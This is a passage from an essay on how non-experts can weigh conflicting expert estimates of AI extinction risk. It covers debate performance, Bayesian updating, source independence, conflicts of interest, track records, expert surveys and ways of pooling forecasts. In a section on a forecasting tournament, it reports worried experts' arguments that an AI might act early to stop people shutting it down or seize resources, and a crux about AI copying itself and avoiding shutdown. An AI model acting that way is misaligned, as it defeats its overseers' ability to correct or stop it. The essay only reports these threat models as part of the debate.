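- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson claims that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply tests for whether to trust scientists. Her tests consider a scientist's expertise and honesty, whether the scientist answers critics, and whether trustworthy experts agree. She ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields and then active researchers in the relevant field, to that field's leaders at the top.

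Anderson demonstrates her tests on global warming, a favourable case because climate science is an established field whose members largely agree. She too advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus exists.

### What a debate can show

Many of the statements in an expert's argument are ones that only specialists can check, so Goldman doubts that a novice can often see for herself that the argument works. But he thinks she can learn something from how a debate goes:

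1. One expert answers every point her rival makes, while he leaves her points unanswered.
2. The best explanation is that she knows more about the subject or has better methods.
3. An expert who knows more is more likely to be right.

The novice can then infer that this expert's conclusion is probably the correct one.

The two sides in debates about AI risk rarely run out of answers. Gowers's description of layers of objections and replies suggests that both have had years to prepare. An expert who runs out may simply be new to the argument. A machine-learning researcher who has seldom thought about extinction would probably lose a debate to Nate Soares, who argues about it for a living, whichever of them is right. Knowing more of the arguments also makes someone more likely to be right only if the arguments are good, and an astrologer can know astrology thoroughly without being right.

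Goldman admits that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. Grundmann, in a later essay called *Experts*, gives no substantial weight to a good performance in debate, because a quack can do as well as a real expert and a novice would need expertise to tell good objections from ones that only sound good.

A debate is useful for exposing someone who doesn't answer objections. In an example of Anderson's, a man who denies evolution says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not replied. She could also notice if someone said that an AI can't be dangerous because it has no wants, heard an explanation of instrumental convergence, and then said again that it has no wants. This would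 show that he is a poor guide, but not that his opponent's estimate of the risk is correct.

### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule can also show how much an expert's warning should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and hears a warning from an executive who would give it 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate should rise from 5% to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4), or about 7%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a researcher who would resign from a good job to warn the public 30% of the time if the danger were real, but only 5% of the time if it weren't. That warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the reader's estimate from 5% to 24%.

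The researcher was less likely than the executive to speak out in either case, but this doesn't weaken the warning, because only the ratio between the two cases matters. These numbers are invented, and a real reader would have to guess her own. Still, the example shows why it is useful to ask whether an expert, including one who says there is nothing to fear, would have said the same thing even if it were false.

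### Why ten people can be one source

Ten warnings as weak as the executive's, each reached independently, would together be about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times more likely if the danger were real than if it were not, and should raise the reader's estimate to 75%. If nine of the ten people were repeating the first, her estimate should still be about 7%.

Goldman proves this for two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim H. The strength of their combined evidence is a product of two ratios:

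[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if she agrees with him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as she is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement does add evidence if she has studied the question independently, or if she has checked his reasoning and would have caught some of his mistakes.

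The table extends the example to nine people who each check a little, separately. Each has an 80% chance of agreeing with the first warning if it is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong.

| What the reader learns | How much likelier if the danger is real | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One weak warning | 1.5 times | 7% |
| One weak warning and nine people who repeat it | 1.5 times | 7% |
| One weak warning and nine people who check it a little | 5 times | 21% |
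| One strong warning | 6 times | 24% |
| Ten independent weak warnings | 58 times | 75% |

A reader who saw Hubinger's figure in five headlines had still learned only one man's estimate. Coxon was a second source, but he and Hubinger had worked at the same company and may have relied on some of the same evidence. The hundreds of signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement are stronger evidence than one signature but weaker than hundreds of separate investigations, since some signatories know the research firsthand and others presumably trust those who do. The 241 language models Kauk questioned are an extreme case of overlapping sources, because developers train them on much of the same text.

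In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because followers could add evidence if they had chosen carefully whom to follow. Suppose nine people who are good at judging researchers each look at the whole field and decide to rely on the same researcher. Their choice is evidence that she is reliable, even though none of them has learned anything new about AI. People who share a headline have rarely chosen its source that carefully.

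Goldman points out that when experts are split, a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. So the share of AI researchers who give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction is not, by itself, a reason to side with or against them.

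### Credentials without a discipline

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. A university that awards a chemistry doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and facts chemists consider basic. Nobody can certify expertise in AI extinction risk in the same way, because researchers have not agreed on which methods and facts are basic to it, or even which discipline it belongs to.

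A non-specialist can't decide whom to trust by fame alone, because the most famous experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has long dismissed such fears as overblown. All three would be at the top of Anderson's ranking for machine learning. Their award is evidence that they understand how neural networks learn, but not that they can predict how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

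Estimating extinction risk requires knowledge of machine learning and safety research, but also of how governments behave under pressure (political science) and whether an engineered pathogen could kill everyone (biology). Anyone who gives a single p(doom) therefore has to make judgments outside their own field.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field relies on their own assessment of the evidence to settle a question in another. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) considers such judgments generally unreliable. He describes a dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic in which economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that lockdowns did to public health, though neither group was expert in the whole question.

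Hardwig's physicists had to rely on other specialists too, but they met to argue about the analysis before they published. A person who states a p(doom) has often had to guess at the parts that other specialists would know better. A reader can partly get around this by trusting different experts on different questions. Hubinger is a good person to ask how well alignment methods work, but his job gives him no special insight into whether Congress would act in time.

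### Are the warnings marketing?

Goldman thinks a novice should put more trust in an expert who has no reason to mislead than in a rival who has one. Interests can distort honest opinions as well as encourage lies. He cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well.

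Hardwig explains why an expert's interests matter more to laypeople than to other experts. Other scientists can test a biased colleague's argument, but laypeople have to accept or reject it largely on trust.

AI company staff both warn about the technology and profit from it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings help their business. AI is enormously expensive to develop, its business model is still speculative, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much want to hear that the technology is immensely powerful, and he reasons that if AI could end humanity, it could surely handle routine office work.

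Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but he says executives' warnings about them work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that executives are lying, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. But we can't use it to judge whether the warnings are true, since a true warning can also attract investors.

The charge that a company's warning is marketing matters to a reader only if it means the company would have given the warning even if there were no danger. The warning is then equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so it isn't evidence and she should keep her estimate at 5%. Many people seem to go further and treat a self-interested warning as a sign that the danger is fake, which would make sense only if companies were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger.

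The charge that extinction warnings are marketing is also weaker when applied to customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If warnings of extinction helped sell chatbots, we would expect companies to mention the danger in their advertising. Perhaps the warnings are aimed at investors, but investors also have reason to fear the regulation that such warnings invite.

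The best reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing is that some come from people who don't stand to profit. Alan Turing suggested in 1951, when no company had any AI to sell, that machines would eventually take control. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back. Coxon wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." That statement is weak evidence by itself, since a marketer would write it too, but his resignation is stronger evidence because giving up a job at Anthropic is costly.

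People who resign can still have conflicts of interest. They may keep shares in their old company, raise money for a new organisation, or enjoy the attention. A reader also hears about the people who leave in alarm but not about the colleagues who calmly stay.

Selection of this kind can make a resignation much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who decide independently, and each has a 0.6% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. If the reader had picked out one employee in advance, that person's resignation would be six times as likely if the danger were real. But the chance that at least one employee resigns is 99.8% if the danger is real and 63% if it isn't. News that somebody has resigned is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, and it should raise her estimate from 5% to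 about 8%. If she then learned that only one person had resigned, her estimate should fall well below 5%, because she would have expected about six resignations if the danger were real.

Real employees influence one another, and many may be worried without resigning, so nobody should apply those figures to Anthropic. They do show that a reader needs to know how many people were in a position to warn, as well as how much the person who gave the warning lost by doing so.

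Financial interests can also make people too reassuring. A company that says its models are safe may be trying to keep customers and avoid regulation, so a reader who discounts its warnings should discount its reassurances too. Financial interests can bias whole fields as well. Goldman notes that researchers may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Safety researchers have a reason to make AI sound dangerous, because funders pay them to reduce the danger, while researchers who build more capable systems have a reason to make AI sound manageable.

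The charge is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's warning when nothing else supports it, but it can't explain why so many people with little or nothing to sell have given similar warnings.

### Checking the record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether the prediction was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it is. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that she knows something other people don't, without understanding how she knows it. The astronomer can then vouch for other astronomers, including those she has trained.

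A good track record is evidence of expertise only if the questions were hard to guess. A doctor who chooses the right drug from thousands is unlikely to have been lucky, whereas someone who correctly answers "yes" to three yes-or-no questions about AI may well have been. The old questions must also require the same skill as the new one. Grundmann doubts that track records are a generally useful test, partly because fields such as history and politics don't make predictions in the way that astronomy does. That doubt may apply to AI risk, which depends on politics as well as on computers.

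Anyone can now check who expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so a novice has good evidence about whom to trust on the pace of progress. But the 2022 tournament found no link between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so this evidence doesn't yet help her decide whether to trust the experts who are worried about that risk or those who aren't.

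Vague warnings can't build a track record. Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If everyone is still alive in 2031, he won't have been wrong, because he said "could". The warning may still be true, but people who want laypeople to judge them by their record have to make some predictions that can fail.

### Whether novices can use these tests at all

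Levy agrees that these are the right things to look for, but denies that novices can assess them when experts seriously disagree. He argues that each test requires the expertise it was meant to replace. To decide whether scientists agree for good reasons, a novice has to know how much they ought to rely on one another, which varies by field. To decide whether money has distorted a scientist's judgment, she has to compare its influence with the distortions on the other side, where scientists also need grants and want prestige. A dishonest side will also have worked to make its record and credentials look good.

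Levy thinks a novice who tries to apply these tests anyway is doing something very like epistemic trespassing. He thinks people really use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed that Hinton is a professor, but someone who thinks academics and technology companies are colluding will not. If a person starts by trusting the wrong institutions, careful checking will lead her to trust the wrong experts too.

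Grundmann argues that laypeople should trust science as an institution because it selects trained people, makes them compete, and rewards them for criticising one another. They should accept the view that most scientists in the field hold, and withdraw their trust if they learn that the institution has stopped working properly, as genetics did in the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko. This advice is sensible for climate change but helps less with AI risk, because there is no consensus to follow and because companies keep much of the relevant research secret, so outside scientists can't criticise it.

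Two other replies to Levy work better in the case of AI. The first is that a test can be useful without settling the dispute. Levy argues against the hope that such tests could justify trust from the ground up, but he concedes that they filter out some unreliable sources and that reminders to check credentials or funding sometimes help. A novice needs much less than a full justification for trust if she only wants to know whether a warning should raise her estimate from 5% to 7% or to 24%. She will often get the likelihood ratio wrong, but she can still do better than someone who gives every warning the same weight.

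Some checks don't require expertise. A layperson can see in a few minutes that five articles all quote the same post, although judging whether two scientists depend too much on each other's work takes years of training. She can also find out whether an expert works for an AI company, what outcome and date the expert's estimate refers to, and whether the expert has answered an obvious objection. She can't determine from these checks whether the true risk is 1% or 20%.

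Levy also argues that if track records could settle a long-running dispute, people would already have used them. This argument is more convincing for climate change than for AI, where novices get new evidence every few months as forecasts come due. But it seems largely right for the central question of whether advanced AI would escape control and kill people, because the experts a novice would need to rank disagree about which expertise is relevant.

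Levy proposes improving the sources people rely on instead of asking each person to judge better. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations developed other ways to guarantee quality. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. He recognises that governments or companies could abuse the power to decide who counts as reliable.

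### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

About half of respondents in the *Politico* poll thought the leaders' warnings about extinction were sincere, so it doesn't follow that 74% disbelieve them. A person can decide not to trust an executive to keep building the technology precisely because they think he is sincere about the danger.

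A 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus* by researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans also have a more negative view of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubt AI scientists' prudence and worry about unintended consequences. But views of AI scientists differed less between political parties than views of climate scientists did. If that lasts, AI scientists may be able to reach people in both parties more easily than climate scientists can, despite starting with less trust.

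Experiments on other subjects suggest that listeners consider a speaker's interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave people a statement from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts. An AI executive who warns about AI may benefit from the same effect, but only among listeners who think the warning is bad for business rather than a form of marketing.

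The effect of a trusted source may not last. Hovland and Weiss, in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), had students read articles on subjects such as whether an atomic submarine could be built. Some students were told that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the article, and others that the same article came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims without connecting them to the sources. Similarly, someone who discounts an estimate of AI risk for good reason may remember the estimate a month later but forget the reason.

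## How disagreement among experts is perceived

Laypeople often find that the experts they trust disagree. They may misjudge how much the experts disagree or how many are on each side, and they may blame incompetence or dishonesty when the question is simply hard.

### How far apart the experts are

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 answers are now out of date because AI has advanced so much since, but they show how widely researchers' views varied. For one question, researchers imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then gave a probability to each of five long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* summarises 2,704 responses.

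| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means are about twice the medians at both ends of the scale but close to them in the middle. A minority of researchers evidently gave very high probabilities to a wonderful future, and another minority to a terrible one. Kestin and Soares note that on the survey's question about extinction or severe disempowerment, high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, even further above the median of 5%.

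Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still see some chance of disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A journalist could honestly quote one of these optimists as hopeful about AI or as worried about extinction.

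Some apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and suggests that the existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

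The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded long-range estimates from people who had spent far longer on them. The table gives the medians that Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published for superforecasters and AI specialists.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
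| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 over the same period. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the disagreement.

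The groups disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and specialists gave 6%. Without that assumption, similar sets of respondents had given 0.225% and 2%, so assuming AGI narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. The comparison is slightly inexact because the later question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction.

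Much of the remaining disagreement was about how AI could kill everyone, and why it would. Sceptical teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Worried teams replied that an AI might act early to prevent people from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need, and that it might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI because it ran them more efficiently, or keep control because handing them over seemed too dangerous. They further disagreed about whether AI would improve itself too quickly for anyone to react. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them still divided on this question.

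Although superforecasters and experts disagreed about the probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks. A layperson who heard only the probabilities would miss this agreement, which matters more to a donor than the disagreement does.

We can't infer what experts in general believe from the tournament. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement gives extinction risk a high priority. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics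 and nuclear war, so part of the difference may be a general readiness to expect disaster.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. The top fifth of specialists on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.24% by 2100, but that group was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may reflect how often they talk. The two groups have been about equally accurate overall on short-range questions, though Todd found that superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress more.

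Small probabilities are also hard to express. In a related survey of the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A researcher at the institute thought this would affect superforecasters and experts less, which is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate severalfold.

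### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though they discussed the questions in teams and could earn cash bonuses for persuading others. This suggests that experts don't disagree mainly because they haven't heard one another's arguments, but participants blamed the format. One had worked with about a dozen mostly anonymous users and often waited more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that such a complicated subject could be discussed well in comment threads.

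The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The 22 participants included a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters. After eight weeks, neither group had moved much towards the other, and the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics.

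They also looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would most change participants' estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe if it turned out to be true. On average, they expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-point gap in their estimates by about one percentage point.

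The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Someone who knew only the sceptics' 0.12% estimate might wrongly conclude that they thought AI was safe.

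The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they think the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to adapt, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting an outcome with no precedent. The concerned group thought that AI more capable than people would be dangerous by default, so the lack of precedent did not reassure them. Evidence about next year's models does little to settle this disagreement.

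Field found a similar pattern in his survey of AI experts. Some tended to see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, and experts who agreed with one claim were more likely to agree with related ones. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
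| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Even here there was some agreement. 77% of the experts agreed with the last statement and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think that the danger deserves attention but that other people exaggerate it, a view that is rarely represented in debates.

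### Incompetence, bias or a hard question

*Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) examines how Americans explain disagreements among experts. Dieckmann and Johnson later sorted the explanations into three groups. People may think that some experts are incompetent or used poor methods, that interests and values have biased them, or that the subject is so complex and uncertain that good experts can reach different conclusions.

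People with less education and weaker numerical skills were more inclined to blame expert disagreement on incompetence, and less inclined to attribute it to the world being complex and random. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people statistics would change their explanations. Experts do sometimes disagree because some of them are incompetent or biased.

Each explanation is partly right about AI risk. The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, which supports a mild version of the charge of incompetence. But the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so the same charge could be made against them. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" also doesn't mean that arguments using it are correct.

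Bias explains less of the disagreement than a suspicious reader might expect, although it is harder to dismiss because people on both sides have something to gain. If commercial interest were the main reason for complacency, industry staff should be less worried than academics on every question. They were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated, but slightly less likely to think that we can always turn AIs off. The industry group was small, so the safest conclusion is that the two groups are similar and that both differ sharply from safety researchers.

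Experts probably disagree mainly because the question is hard. Informed people who broadly agreed that powerful AI was coming still gave risk estimates that differed more than a hundredfold after weeks of argument. A layperson who instead blames the disagreement on incompetence will ignore all the experts, and one who blames it on dishonesty will probably believe whichever side she distrusts least.

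How experts express uncertainty can affect how people explain expert disagreement. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that open disagreement between experts often reduced trust or belief, while technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually did not. A panel that reports "between 1% and 20%" may therefore seem more competent than two experts who argue on television for 1% and 20%, even if the panel's range only combines the same two opinions.

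### One expert from each side

Perceived consensus is the share of experts a person believes hold a given view, which may differ from the true share. False balance can distort this perception by presenting two sides as equally supported when most experts favor one. A common example is a broadcast that gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies that the climate is warming.

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether people can correct for false balance. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall, and their ratings differed less between issues on which nearly all the panel agreed and issues on which it was split. They were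 also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

The comments gave reasons, but they did not change how many experts held each view. A good reason might sensibly change a reader's view of the issue, but it shouldn't change her estimate of how many experts agree. An article on AI risk that quotes two opposing experts may therefore still mislead people, even if it also accurately reports the percentage of experts who agree.

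Even a count of expert answers can be uninformative. *Does AI pose an existential risk* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, October 2025) presents yes-or-no answers from five Australian academics and researchers, and its introduction says that three of the five answered no. Readers could easily conclude that a modest majority of experts reject the idea.

| Expert | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
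| Aaron Snoswell | No | The danger lies in people's poor choices, and current AI is brittle |
| Niusha Shafiabady | Yes | More capable AI makes large-scale misuse likelier and can erode human control |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley | No | Any threat comes from the people who build, fund and regulate AI |
| Seyedali Mirjalili | Yes | People may use AI for war and mass surveillance |
| Simon Coghlan | No | There is little evidence that superintelligence is coming soon |

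Mirjalili said yes because people might destroy civilisation with AI, and he worried less about AI taking over by itself. Bentley said no because any threat would be human. They seem to agree that the danger comes from people but disagree about whether to call it an AI risk. Snoswell and Shafiabady also gave opposite answers, but both wanted stronger oversight of how people develop AI.

A yes-or-no question also leaves out the probability. Shafiabady cited a median estimate of about 5% among researchers and called it small but not negligible. Another expert who believed the same figure could have answered no, reasoning that extinction was very unlikely. Coghlan answered no but said that nobody could rule out a breakthrough, so his answer did not mean a probability of 0%.

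Five people would be too few to show what most experts think, even if the editors had picked them at random. If 80% of all experts would say no, there is about a 20% chance that five of them would split three noes to two yeses. If only 40% would say no, the chance is about 23%, so readers can hardly use the split to tell a large majority from a minority. Editors also choose experts partly to get a variety of answers, which makes a close split even more likely.

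The reasons can also go out of date. Snoswell and Coghlan relied partly on how poorly models reasoned in 2025. AI has since solved a major open problem in mathematics, which weakens that argument but not their argument that human choices are what matter. The article also disclosed that Snoswell had been on a team with an OpenAI research grant that had since ended. A reader who tends to attribute disagreement to bias could focus on the grant and miss that Snoswell and Mirjalili had similar worries.

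It would be hard to prove false balance in this article, or in most articles about AI extinction, because that would require a known majority, and the size of the majority depends on the claim. Researchers in the 2023 survey were fairly evenly split over whether an outcome as bad as extinction had at least a 10% chance, so one quotation from each side would be about right. They would be far less evenly split over whether the chance is above zero, which most would accept, or whether extinction is more likely than not, which most would reject.

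### What consensus messages can do

Climate communicators had a different problem, since scientists overwhelmingly agreed but the public didn't know it. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. According to their gateway belief model, a message about consensus works in steps:

1. A person reads that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.
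2. She raises her estimate of how many scientists agree.
3. She becomes surer that climate change is real and caused by people, and more worried about it.
4. These beliefs make her more likely to support public action.

There is good evidence that telling people about a scientific consensus makes them perceive more agreement among experts, but much weaker evidence that it changes their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one consensus message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read a message would rank at about the 71st percentile of non-readers for perceived consensus and about the 55th for belief.

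A later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries found much the same. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, report that the standard message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about science, criticised the original model in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He reanalysed the 2015 data and found that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original analysis had instead estimated the message's indirect effect through perceived consensus. People who raised their estimate of the consensus also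 tended to change other beliefs, but that correlation does not show that one change caused the other. The model's developers rejected the criticism and later reported a larger replication.

The meta-analysis suggests that Kahan was too pessimistic about beliefs, since a small effect appears across many experiments. But he was right to doubt that a large change in perceived consensus would produce a large change in anything else. This is not too surprising, because many people's views on climate policy depend on what they value and whom they trust, and learning what percentage of scientists agree doesn't change either.

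Expert opinion on AI risk has no equivalent of the 97% consensus reported among climate scientists. Someone applying the gateway model could still report a narrower claim on which experts do agree. For example, 77% of the experts in Field's survey said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That would be accurate as a report of one small survey, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean that 77% expect a catastrophe, and a headline could easily give that impression.

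Communicators could also report the split itself, but an accurate description might weaken support for regulation. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced Americans' support for action, and the split over AI is much wider. However, most people's support may not rest on expert agreement. In an AI Impacts experiment, an argument from expert opinion had only a weak effect on people's estimates.

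A consensus message aims to move people towards a known answer. When experts are split, the aim has to be to give people an accurate idea of the split, so lower support would not mean that the report had failed. Researchers could check people's understanding by asking them what share of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad.

### What to do with 1% and 20%

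Suppose a reader trusts 100 experts equally, and half put the risk of extinction at 1% while the other half put it at 20%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 10.5%. Another method is to average the odds geometrically. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so:

√(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 1/19.9, which is a probability of about 4.8%

The median is not a useful summary here because it would be 1% if one expert moved from the higher group to the lower, and 20% if one moved the other way.

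The arithmetic mean makes sense if one group understands the situation and the other doesn't, and the reader can't tell which. It is like drawing a marble from one of two bags chosen by a coin toss. If 1% of the marbles in one bag and 20% in the other are black, the chance of drawing a black one is 10.5%.

The geometric mean makes sense if all the experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing and tend to be wrong by a multiple. Odds of 1 to 19.9 are about five times the lower group's odds and a fifth of the higher group's, so this method treats both groups as equally far off. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds of extinction, the combined estimate rises from 4.8% to about 9.1%, whether the odds are averaged before or after doubling. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the experts' new estimates gives 17.7%, but updating the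 old average gives 19%.

Jaime Sevilla (2021) recommends the geometric method in *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds*, partly because it has done better on past questions with known answers. But forecasters on such questions often agree on how things work and differ in details, which isn't true of experts on extinction. An extreme answer can also dominate the result. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a million, the geometric method gives 3.4%, while the arithmetic mean is 9%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric result zero. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to one high answer among low ones. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, it gives 9.9%, while the geometric method gives 2%.

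| Estimates, with equal weight | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% (the example) | 10.5% | 4.8% |
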